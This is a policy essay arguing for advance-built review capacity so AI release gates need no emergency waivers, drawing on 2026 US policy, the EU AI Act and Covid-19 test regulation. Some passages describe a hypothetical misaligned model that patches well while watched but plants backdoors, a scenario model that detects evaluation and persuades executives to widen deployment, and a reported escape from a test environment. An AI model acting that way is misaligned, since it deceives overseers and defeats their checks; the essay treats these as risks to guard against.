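# Building fast review capacity in advance so AI emergencies need no waivers

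## Release gates, emergency waivers and the case for preparing

A release gate is a check that an AI model must pass before its developer deploys it or gives it to a wider group of users. A waiver is official permission to skip such a check. In a war, a cyberattack or a race with a rival, officials may waive a release gate for the stated reason that review takes too long. One way to remove that reason is to do much of the review work before an emergency, so that a review takes days and nobody has to choose between safety and speed. The idea has a precedent in public health, the 100 Days Mission, whose goal is to have vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

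### What a gate checks and who runs it

Evaluators at a release gate study what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains once people use it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, covers all three. It lists five dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), and AI that speeds up the development of further AI. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) has a similar list of four: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

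These dangers are hard to measure. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that takes its title from the OpenAI proposal, finds that evaluators have no agreed methods even for cyber and weapons capabilities. The gap is worst for loss of control and self-accelerating AI development.

Developers run most release gates themselves. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to test its most capable models before deployment and to withhold them from the public unless safeguards are in place. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the testers report to senior leaders, including the head of the team that built it, and those leaders make a "go/no-go decision". The study scored Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can challenge management about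 risk.

Outside groups also test models before release. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, gets pre-release access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. So does the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's evaluation body, which has testing agreements with both companies and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic also submits its systems to the UK AI Security Institute.

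In the United States this government testing is voluntary. In *Check Before Launch*, the think tank Third Way wants to make it compulsory and bar the release of any model that fails. It also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small. In China, public-facing AI services able to sway opinion must already pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The assessment mainly covers content, discrimination and reliability, and Zhang and colleagues propose adding tests for catastrophic risks.

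### What a waiver does

In a hypothetical case, the patching example, attackers have found a severe flaw in software that hospitals, banks and power companies all run, and they are breaking into more systems every hour. An AI developer has an unreleased model that can locate the flaw in each organisation's systems, write a patch and install it, but the model has not been through its release gate. The case is close to current policy. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to frontier models for cyber defence, where appropriate.

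There are four ways to respond. Under a full review, evaluators run every test the gate normally requires, and the hospitals wait. Under an expedited review, evaluators work faster than usual but still decide before release, and they can refuse. Under a review after release, the hospitals get the model at once and evaluators test it while it is in use. The fourth option is to give the hospitals the model with no review at all.

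Releasing a model before review, or without any, requires a waiver because the model reaches its users unchecked. Expedited review does not require one. It differs from a waiver mainly because evaluators can refuse the release, and its length has little to do with the distinction. If evaluators test a model for a week but have no authority to block its release, officials have in effect waived the gate.

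A later review gives more protection if the release can be undone. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off access within minutes, though any patches the model has installed remain in place. If the developer has handed out the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, it cannot take them back. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) stress in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that nobody can "unrelease" weights, so they would put the effort into prevention.

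Article 46 of the EU AI Act already provides an emergency waiver for some AI systems. An authority may let a high-risk system onto the market before its provider has completed the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The assessment must then be completed after release "without undue delay". *Recital 130* justifies the waiver on the grounds that rapid access to a new technology may be crucial for health and safety. The waiver applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them, not to frontier models as such, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect.

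A missed deadline can also act as a waiver. OpenAI proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the agency has the staff and expertise for it. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed the legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could deploy "without penalty", and no official would have to decide to waive the review. Khan concludes that such a gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

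Anthropic describes an option with the opposite default. If the independent evaluator lacked enough time or access to do the job properly, that would count as a violation, and the agency could seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. Because the developer would bear the consequences of slow review, it would have a reason to help speed it up. Anthropic offers this as one of several possible designs, some of which would leave the remedies to a court.

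### Why misalignment raises the stakes

Most product defects become obvious in use. If a model writes bad patches, machines will crash and operators will notice. A misaligned model, however, might write excellent patches while people are watching and leave backdoors in some of the systems it repairs.

In the patching example, such a model would have administrator access to thousands of organisations within a day, and their staff, tired and under attack, would install its code without reading it. In calmer times, a developer might widen access over months and watch for trouble at each step. In an emergency, access widens within hours, while the people who would normally watch for trouble are busy with the attackers. The gate may be the last chance to test the model in isolation, for instance by giving it code to repair when it appears that nobody will inspect the result.

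Wasil and colleagues describe something similar in one of their scenarios. A company's tests show that its new model has dangerous capabilities, but the company uses it internally anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will get there first. The safety team asks for a slowdown, and the leadership refuses. The model produces impressive scientific results, wins executives' trust and persuades them to deploy it more widely. Wasil and colleagues offer the story as an illustration and think this exact course of events is unlikely.

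In the same scenario, the model can recognise when it is being evaluated, and the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were planning to deceive them. A release gate might therefore not catch a misaligned model. How likely it is to do so depends on the tests used, and Khan notes that the field has not yet agreed on tests for loss of control.

### The argument in four premises

The case for preparing fast reviews runs as follows:

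1. Officials waive gates largely because review is slow.
2. Evaluators can do much of the slow work beforehand.
3. The fast review that results can still catch serious flaws and refuse release.
4. Leaders who have such a review available will use it instead of a waiver.

If all four hold, a government that prepares in peacetime should need few waivers or none.

The claim about slowness depends on why officials grant waivers. If a minister waives the gate in the patching example because the review would take six weeks and the attacks require a faster response, a three-day review would address that reason. But if the minister has already promised the model to the hospitals, or simply thinks the reviewers are too cautious, a shorter review would remove the excuse for a waiver without changing the motive.

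How much time preparation saves depends on how reviewers spend their time now. Suppose, as an illustrative example, that a review takes 30 days: ten to write and check the tests, five to arrange access and secure computers, ten to run the tests, and five to interpret the results and decide. Reviewers could do the first 15 days' work before the model exists, but they need the model for the rest. More people and computing power would shorten the remaining 15 days, but only to the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence.

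Preparation takes several forms. An evaluation suite is a maintained set of tests, with the software to run them and rules for reading the results. A standing review team is a group of evaluators whom an agency or company keeps on staff, so that nobody has to assemble one after an emergency begins. Surge capacity is extra people and computing power that the team can call up within days under agreements already signed. In a drill, the whole group practises the procedure, either by talking it through (a tabletop exercise) or by carrying it out in full.

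A fast review is of little use if it becomes a formality. The main danger is a false negative, where the review clears a model that has a serious flaw. In one respect this is worse than openly waiving the review, because a hospital that knows nobody has checked the model may limit the model's access and keep a person watching it, while a hospital with a certificate has less reason to take those precautions.

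The claim that leaders will use a fast review once they have one is easy to overlook because it seems natural, but leaders have reasons to prefer a waiver. In the patching example, a waiver avoids the three more days of break-ins that even a three-day review would allow. It also avoids the risk of a refusal, which would leave the leader with no model and a lot to explain.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, granted the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. A weaker conclusion is easier to defend. If slow review causes even some waivers, preparation could prevent some of those, though it would remain to be shown that this benefit justifies the preparation.

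### Where the proposal comes from

This argument draws on several sources, most of which are about responding to an AI crisis and discuss release gates only briefly or not at all.

Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. They wanted an office for AI emergency preparedness, modeled on the White House office for pandemics, with written plans, "triggers" for activating them, and regular drills. They would also place government auditors inside AI companies, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants. One of their ideas amounts to a release gate. For models that pose credible national security risks, the government could forbid releasing the weights or demand a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low. They did not propose a faster check for emergencies.

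Their scenarios also fit poorly with the premise that slowness is the problem. In one, a company has time to review a model but still makes the wrong decision. It finds dangerous biological capabilities and adds safeguards, which some of its scientists warn may not hold. The executives side with the less worried scientists and publish the weights, and within months users find a cheap way around the safeguards.

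The proposal for surge capacity comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, together with Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), O'Brien, Williams and colleagues ask how the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks, when its hiring typically takes months. They consider only incidents already under way, not prevention, so release gates are outside their scope. But the skills they list as needed include model evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so some of the same people could staff an emergency review.

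*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes a little closer to proposing release gates. It recommends contingency plans "to allow expedited policy action" and a ready plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary testing proves inadequate. CNAS has also highlighted OpenAI's disclosure of the first publicly known case in which AI models escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internet without permission. An emergency review would need a test environment that reliably contains the models, and building one in a hurry would be risky.

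*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the most general case for preparing. It objects to ranking threats by likelihood and preparing only for the top few. Britain's risk register put an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues would instead collect deliberately varied scenarios, identify the government capabilities each one calls for, and build those that are useful across many of them. The same objection would apply to an evaluation suite that covers only last year's threats.

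Their paper discusses release tests as background. It describes "if-then commitments", where a developer promises particular safeguards once a model reaches a particular level of danger, and they want states to be able to verify and enforce these promises. Zhang and colleagues make the link to emergencies more directly, saying that a developer that has fixed its tests, thresholds and safeguards in advance has already done part of its emergency planning. Neither group proposes a fast release review.

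Khan makes the clearest link between a gate's strength and its reviewers' capacity, arguing that a compulsory evaluation would have real force only once CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. That standard is for ordinary times, but in the patching example CAISI would have to meet it within days, while the attacks continued.

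## Are checks waived because review is slow?

The case for preparing fast reviews rests on the premise that officials waive pre-release checks largely because review is slow. Two American decisions from the first half of 2026 bear on this premise. The White House bargained over how many days the government should get to examine new models, and the Pentagon created a board that can set aside rules that delay its use of AI, including testing rules.

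### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

President Trump planned to sign Executive Order 14409 on 21 May 2026. The draft invited AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, and on 2 June he signed a version that shortened the maximum to 30 days.

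Reports of Trump's reasons differ. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, cites Politico's account that he "abruptly rejected" the draft after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* attributes the delay to industry concerns about overregulation. Your AI Reference's *Trump signs AI security order requiring voluntary 30-day government review* (2026) gives a third explanation, credited to the Council on Foreign Relations, that officials feared the draft would weaken American competitiveness with China. Only some of this is about time, since a person can object to overregulation however quick the review is.

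The changes to the text are better evidence than the reported motives. LaCasse found the signed order almost identical to the draft except for the shorter window. The only other difference BGR noticed in the section on frontier models was that the Secretary of Commerce had been added to the officials consulted. So the clause ruling out compulsory licensing was probably already in the draft, and it had not been enough to get the draft signed. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, press reports described the cut from 90 days to 30 as critical to winning over a sceptical industry.

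Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thinks the cut mattered less. Cooksey thinks Sacks delayed the order but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed "practically the same document". Cooksey also says the industry still fears that a voluntary system will later become mandatory, and a shorter review does not address that fear.

The bargaining also seems to have had little to do with how long the tests take. None of these accounts mentions an estimate of the work involved, and 30 days falls between the two figures under negotiation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a review too short to identify the risks as a possible gap in the scheme. If the reviewers had been able to show that they could do a sound job in 14 days, they would have had little reason to ask for 90. The episode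 supports the premise in one respect, because the length of a review affected whether a president would accept it. But Trump was deciding whether to set up a review in ordinary times, not whether to waive one in an emergency.

### Is there a binding gate to waive?

A voluntary framework needs no waiver, because a developer that cannot spare 30 days can decline to take part. The order's text in the Federal Register also bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump could not have created such a requirement by order alone anyway, because he cited no statute that would allow it and the courts would have stopped him.

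The review under the order also falls short of a full release gate. The National Security Agency (NSA) measures a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then consult officials about which trusted partners should get the model early. The order contains no pass mark and no test for misalignment.

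Officials wrote the detailed framework over the summer and did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House, reports that officials from across the administration take part in the 30-day review. It also reports that the framework leaves out open models, whose developers cannot take back the weights once they are published.

The word "voluntary" soon became doubtful. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and the public lost access to the models. The government later let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. The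 German broadcaster DW reported that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for security risks and dealing with them.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

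Commentators on the left and the right have called this de facto licensing, including Adam Conner in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026). If they are right, the United States in effect licenses models without publishing the tests or the standard for passing them. Outsiders could not tell whether a model had passed the tests or officials had waived them.

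Later steps have added promises without legal force. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that gives each until 31 December to set up an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor. The accord carries no penalties for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the Commerce Secretary order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.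 Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait, but an agency could use the time to prepare to review quickly.

None of the three is law. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety and report serious incidents, but they do not need a regulator's approval before release. The UK has no statute on frontier models, and its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. As of December 2026, no law in the US, the EU or the UK requires a frontier model to pass a government review before release. Nobody has therefore waived such a requirement in an emergency, so the evidence has to come from related rules.

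### The Pentagon's "blockers"

The US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, has many binding rules about what it may put into use. Its leaders have openly said they want to waive some of these rules for AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out this policy in an AI strategy memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026).

Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", Hegseth tells the department to "eliminate blockers to" activities including test and evaluation, certification, data sharing, contracting, hiring, and authorizations to operate, which are the security approvals that software needs before it runs on a military network. The wording is ambiguous. A blocker to testing could be something that delays tests, such as a shortage of secure computers, and removing it would make testing faster. But the list ends with "other policies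 that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that the testing rules are themselves an obstacle.

The memorandum contains measures that fit both readings. Hegseth asks for rapid "reciprocity" on authorizations to operate, so that one part of the department accepts a security approval that another part has already given, which saves time and keeps the check. He also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which is to meet monthly and has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that the department has written for itself. The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has put into law, such as the operational testing that major weapons programmes must complete before full production.

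Hegseth attaches no conditions to the board's power. The board can grant waivers without an emergency, the waivers need not expire, and nobody has to run the skipped test afterwards. The board meets only once a month, so it is poorly suited to emergencies, though it can pass urgent matters up for immediate resolution. Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and expects the race in military AI to last for the foreseeable future. On that view, the emergency has no end and waivers become a routine management tool.

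The pressure on testing comes mainly from a deadline. Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion in choosing which models to buy. Officials in charge of the leading projects must report their deployment speed every month, so an official whose tests take 40 days will miss a target that superiors are watching. The memorandum also calls for measuring how much people use the systems and what difference they make, but not for counting the faults that testers find.

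The department argues that delay also harms people. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that, in a speech at SpaceX three days later, Hegseth classed barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the board, has stressed that the department has long used too little AI. Test reports don't record soldiers who die because they lacked a better tool, so a department that counts only the failures of fielded systems will tend to be too slow.

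Even if all this is right, it shows only that delay is harmful. A review that fitted inside the 30 days would meet Hegseth's target without a waiver. Reviewers might be able to start earlier. The NSA belongs to the department, and under Executive Order 14409 the government may have had a model for up to 30 days before the developer's other partners receive it. Developers would have to agree to their models being used for this. The department has looked for this kind of solution before. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) responded to a request for ways to make the department's testing faster and more efficient.

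*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a law article from George Washington University, criticises the memorandum for treating oversight and speed as a zero-sum trade. It mainly objects that the strategy turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". A programme manager plans for a required test from the start, but if a board can remove the test, the manager has a reason to spend that time preparing a waiver request instead.

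The article also reports that the department's acquisition workforce has shrunk through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. The officials who remain have wider powers to waive rules but less capacity to judge when they should. The staff losses probably also make reviews even slower, which makes the case for waiving them look stronger each year. If so, some of the delay that officials complain about results from their own staffing decisions, and a prepared review team would address it directly.

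There appears to be no public record of the board waiving a test for an AI system. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describe the board's powers but give no example of their use. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the board was new when both were written and the department has little reason to publicize its waivers. Without such a record, readers can learn from the memorandum what the department's leaders intend, but not which checks they have dropped or why.

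### Waivers written into rules

Two older texts provide for waivers in more detail. Under the emergency waiver in Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on sale) can permit a high-risk system for a limited period while its conformity assessment continues. The authority must have an exceptional reason of public security, people's life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets, and it must conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. Other member states and the European Commission then have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have an unjustified permission withdrawn.

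This part of Article 46 comes close to an expedited review, since the authority has to assess the system and can refuse permission. The urgency clause in the second paragraph goes further. It lets police and civil protection authorities use a system without first getting permission if there is an urgent and exceptional reason of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during the use or soon after it. If the regulator refuses, they must stop at once and discard all of the system's output. This limits later harm but can't reverse harm already done, such as a raid on the wrong house.

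No authority has yet needed Article 46, because the duties it suspends do not yet apply. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive fields such as policing and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

As issued in January 2023, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon lets commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and that its makers have a sound plan for testing it. The Deputy Secretary may waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the legal review is still required.

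The directive is a non-statutory requirement, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could also waive parts of it, even without an urgent need. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention the directive or explain how the two powers relate to each other.

Both texts evidently treat waivers as a response to lack of time. This is especially clear in Article 46, where the ordinary permission lasts only while the assessment is under way, so a faster assessment means a shorter waiver. But such a rule shows only which reasons officials are allowed to give. An official who wants to avoid a check for some other reason will still plead urgency if that is the lawful ground. A large number of urgent requests would therefore prove little about why officials made them.

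### Motives other than time

One such motive is fear of refusal. Developers who join the US framework may face what the Congressional Research Service calls more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break it. In June 2026 they also saw the government withdraw a competitor's models from the public. Such developers may worry more about what officials will find and do than about losing 30 days. A commander or minister who has already promised a system to people in danger may also fear refusal more than delay.

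Leaders may also waive review to protect secrets, because a review shows the reviewers what a model can do and sometimes what operation it is meant for. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems creates a target for attackers. The White House has also avoided sharing its own rules widely. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A leader worried about secrecy will avoid even a fast outside review, so reviewers with security clearances would help more than faster reviewers.

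Some officials may not believe in the risk. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment can be read this way, but he is comparing two risks and calls neither imaginary. In May 2026, according to Politico as relayed by LaCasse, he led the faction in the administration that wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models such as Mythos, for fear that foreign adversaries would turn them into weapons. Four months earlier he had been removing obstacles to the military's own use of AI. He apparently takes the danger seriously when a model might reach an enemy but discounts it when his own department is the user. That makes misalignment easy to overlook in a model that Americans control, however quickly reviewers could test for it.

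Officials can also use waivers to show resolve. Hegseth told his audience at SpaceX that "we are blowing up these barriers", and announced a "SWAT team" to do it. An official who wants to look decisive gains more from abolishing a test than from speeding it up. But a department may talk this way while its engineers still run the tests. Without a record of actual waivers, it is hard to know how much of the policy is for show.

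### The one-day test

One question separates most of these explanations: would the official still have sought the waiver if the full review, with the same tests, quality and power to refuse, took only one day? If the official would have accepted the one-day review, slowness was the decisive reason for the waiver, and preparation addresses the right problem. If not, faster review won't reduce the demand for waivers.

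In the patching example, a minister who is worried about delay will probably accept a one-day review, because knowing that the patches contain no backdoors is worth one more day of break-ins. A minister who fears a refusal will hesitate, because a refusal tomorrow is as awkward as one in six weeks. A minister who wants to keep the model secret will ask who the reviewers are.

Disbelief in the risk is harder to detect. An official who thinks a model is almost certainly safe may still accept a one-day review. If the same official waives a longer one, the waiver depended on both the slowness and the disbelief. Preparing fast review in advance works in this case too, without changing the official's mind about the risk. It fails only with people who disbelieve so firmly, or dislike regulators so strongly, that even a day seems wasted.

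One day is an arbitrary figure, and some emergencies move faster. Police using the urgency clause of Article 46 may face a threat to someone's life within the hour. They would refuse a one-day review only because it is too slow, but the test would wrongly suggest another motive. In such cases, the test should use whatever delay the emergency allows. If it allows only minutes, reviewers can help only if they have already checked that particular system.

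The drafting of Executive Order 14409 partly tests this. The review window shrank by two thirds, little else changed, and Trump signed. But some of the industry wanted 14 days, and by Cooksey's account the fear of a mandatory system remained. So a shorter review won over some opponents but would probably never win over the rest. The evidence from the Pentagon memorandum is more mixed. A one-day review would meet the 30-day target and remove the department's best argument for waiving tests, but Hegseth gave the board a general power to waive rules without having to show that a test would take too long.

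This evidence therefore doesn't establish that officials waive checks largely because review is slow. It is reasonable to believe that slowness causes some waivers and makes others easier to defend, but the share it causes is unknown. Better evidence has to come from fields with a longer record, such as US regulation of Covid-19 antibody tests in 2020, when regulators dropped a check and later restored it, or the American surveillance court, where officials have been able to use or avoid a fast procedure.

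Governments could also collect better evidence on why AI checks are waived. They could require anyone who requests a waiver to state in writing the longest review they would accept, and keep the answers for later inspection. If most requesters named a figure such as three days, reviewers would know how fast they needed to be. If an official answered that no review would be acceptable, the person deciding on the request would know that time was not the obstacle.

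## Covid-19 tests: a check dropped and then rebuilt

On 16 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell Covid-19 antibody tests that it had not reviewed. Many turned out to be poor, and seven weeks later the agency began requiring review again. US health agencies then built shared laboratories and procedures that made reviews faster.

A new medical test normally needs the FDA's approval or clearance, which requires reasonable assurance that the test is safe and effective. In a declared emergency, the agency can instead grant an emergency use authorization after a faster review with a lower standard of evidence. The developer must show only that the test may reasonably be believed effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks.

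### The shortage of February 2020

The FDA's first emergency review of a Covid-19 test took one day, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a study by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) completed its application on 3 February, and the FDA authorised the test the next day. The CDC made the test available to 115 laboratories, and by 12 February, 26 public health laboratories had reported trouble with one of its components. An FDA official who visited the CDC concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing had caused the fault. A longer review of the application would therefore probably have missed the fault too.

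The FDA authorized no other test until 29 February. It had assumed that dozens of public health laboratories were using the CDC's test, and did not learn until 21 February that only seven were. Private developers wanted to supply tests, but they needed samples from infected patients to show that their tests worked, and few could get them. Of 226 developers who told the inspector general they had looked for such material, 173 had found it at least somewhat challenging to obtain.

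Much of the delay therefore came before the FDA had anything to review. An agreement on sharing samples might have shortened that part of the delay, but extra reviewers would not have. Jeffrey Shuren, who led the FDA's device centre, and Timothy Stenzel, its head of diagnostics, put such an agreement first among their lessons in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article excerpted in the laboratory magazine CLP.

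### Release first, review later or never

On 29 February the FDA allowed laboratories qualified for complex work to start using their own virus tests before it had reviewed them. They had to validate the test and notify the agency first, then apply for authorization within 15 business days. On 16 March the FDA offered the same terms to commercial manufacturers of virus tests.

The 16 March policy on antibody tests, which check blood for signs of a past infection, went further. It let developers sell the tests without ever applying for authorization, as long as they validated them, notified the FDA and warned users that the agency had not reviewed the tests. As a safeguard, the FDA intended that only laboratories with special expertise would use them.

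The FDA treated antibody tests more loosely for two reasons. First, less seemed to be at stake. Shah and Shuren (2020) explained in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that doctors were not supposed to diagnose current infections with them, while researchers needed them quickly to learn how far the virus had spread. Second, the FDA was short of reviewers and wanted them to concentrate on virus tests. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA's microbiology staff handled about 100 applications for diagnostic tests in an ordinary year, but in the spring of 2020 they received more than 100 emergency requests a month. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% of the submissions needed revision.

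Within two weeks of the policy, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, and by the end of April 164 had, Fierce Biotech reported. Some falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their test or that it could diagnose Covid-19. Other tests performed badly. Shuren and Stenzel later partly blamed government officials who were "touting" antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy, according to MedTech Dive.

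Virus tests also had problems. Of the first seven laboratories to use the February policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and the FDA found design or validation problems in the tests of three others. It later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests. Some of those 82 tests may have been accurate, because a validation problem can be a badly designed study of a good test. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not establish how much harm the poor tests did.

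An FDA official told the inspector general that most commercial manufacturers of virus tests applied for authorization before selling, rather than using the waiver the FDA had offered. The reason is unclear, but one developer that sold its test before authorization complained that insurers would not pay for it, and authorization also brought some protection from lawsuits. Some firms may therefore prefer a review to a waiver when passing the review brings such benefits.

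### The check returns in May

On 4 May the FDA told commercial manufacturers of antibody tests to apply for authorization within ten business days or stop distributing their tests. It also published minimum performance figures and templates showing developers what to submit. By then it had authorized only 12 antibody tests, most of them in the previous few days, and more than 200 were at some stage of review.

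The FDA had brought back review, but manufacturers that applied could keep selling while they waited for a decision. The agency still removed many tests from the market. By February 2021 it had taken 225 off its public list, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert, which lets officials stop goods at the border. These figures come from Shuren and Stenzel's second *New England Journal of Medicine* article, excerpted in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021). The two officials called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, had they known in March what they knew by then, they would not have allowed sales without review.

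Other waivers lasted much longer. At the end of September 2021, 370 Covid-19 tests were still on the market under the FDA's relaxed policies while their applications waited for review, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. FDA officials told the auditors that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of these tests grew, but the agency did not start phasing out the policies until November. The FDA had no rule for when such a waiver should begin or end.

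### A panel of blood samples as an evaluation suite

In April 2020 several US health agencies helped the National Cancer Institute set up a laboratory evaluation of antibody tests. Until then the FDA had relied on what manufacturers reported about their own products. In a letter of 29 May, the FDA (2020) listed the institute's new capacity among its reasons for tightening the rules. Britain, France and China had started independent evaluations earlier, and *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*, a case study of the American policy, argues that the two-month delay let poor tests stay on the market.

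The institute's panel was an evaluation suite with known answers and a pass mark. It contained 110 frozen blood samples, 30 with antibodies to the virus and 80 without. Evaluators can be confident of the answers because positive samples come from patients with confirmed infections, and negative ones can come from blood frozen before the virus circulated. The institute assembled three such panels with similar ranges of antibody levels, according to *A Trans-Governmental Collaboration to Independently Evaluate SARS-CoV-2 Serology Assays* (2022). Different manufacturers' tests could therefore be evaluated on panels of similar difficulty.

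The evaluation measured sensitivity, the share of positive samples a test correctly reports as positive, and specificity, the share of negative samples it correctly reports as negative. In a letter of 28 April 2020 the FDA set the pass mark at 90% for sensitivity and 95% for specificity, which on this panel meant getting at least 27 of the 30 positives and 76 of the 80 negatives right. Ten of the negative samples had to come from people with HIV, presumably to check that another infection did not cause a false positive.

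That letter created an "umbrella" authorization, under which the FDA could quickly add any test that had passed on the panel and met its labelling rules. The FDA later revoked it without having added any tests. The panel results were still useful in reviews of individual products. By early 2021 the agency had found that two thirds of the applications for tests evaluated by the institute lacked adequate performance data.

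A panel this small gives only rough estimates. One test in FDA's *EUA Authorized Serology Test Performance* got all 80 negative samples right, but its true specificity could plausibly be as low as 95.4%. Another detected 27 of 30 positives, exactly the pass mark, and its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Shuren and Stenzel said the institute had chosen the panel's size when few samples were available.

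### Why 95% specificity can mislead

When few people have been infected, far fewer than 95% of the positive results from a test with 95% specificity are correct.

Suppose 10,000 people take an antibody test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 5% of them, or 500 people, have had the virus. The test correctly identifies 450 of those 500. It also gives false positives for 5% of the other 9,500, or 475 people. Of the 925 people who test positive, only 450, or about 49%, have had the virus.

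The general formula for the share of positive results that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have antibodies. The same test's positive results are right only about 15% of the time at 1% prevalence, but about 95% of the time at 50% prevalence. The FDA did this calculation for a real product, ADVAITE's RapCov test, which had 90.0% sensitivity and 95.2% specificity, and found that 49.6% of its positive results would be correct at 5% prevalence.

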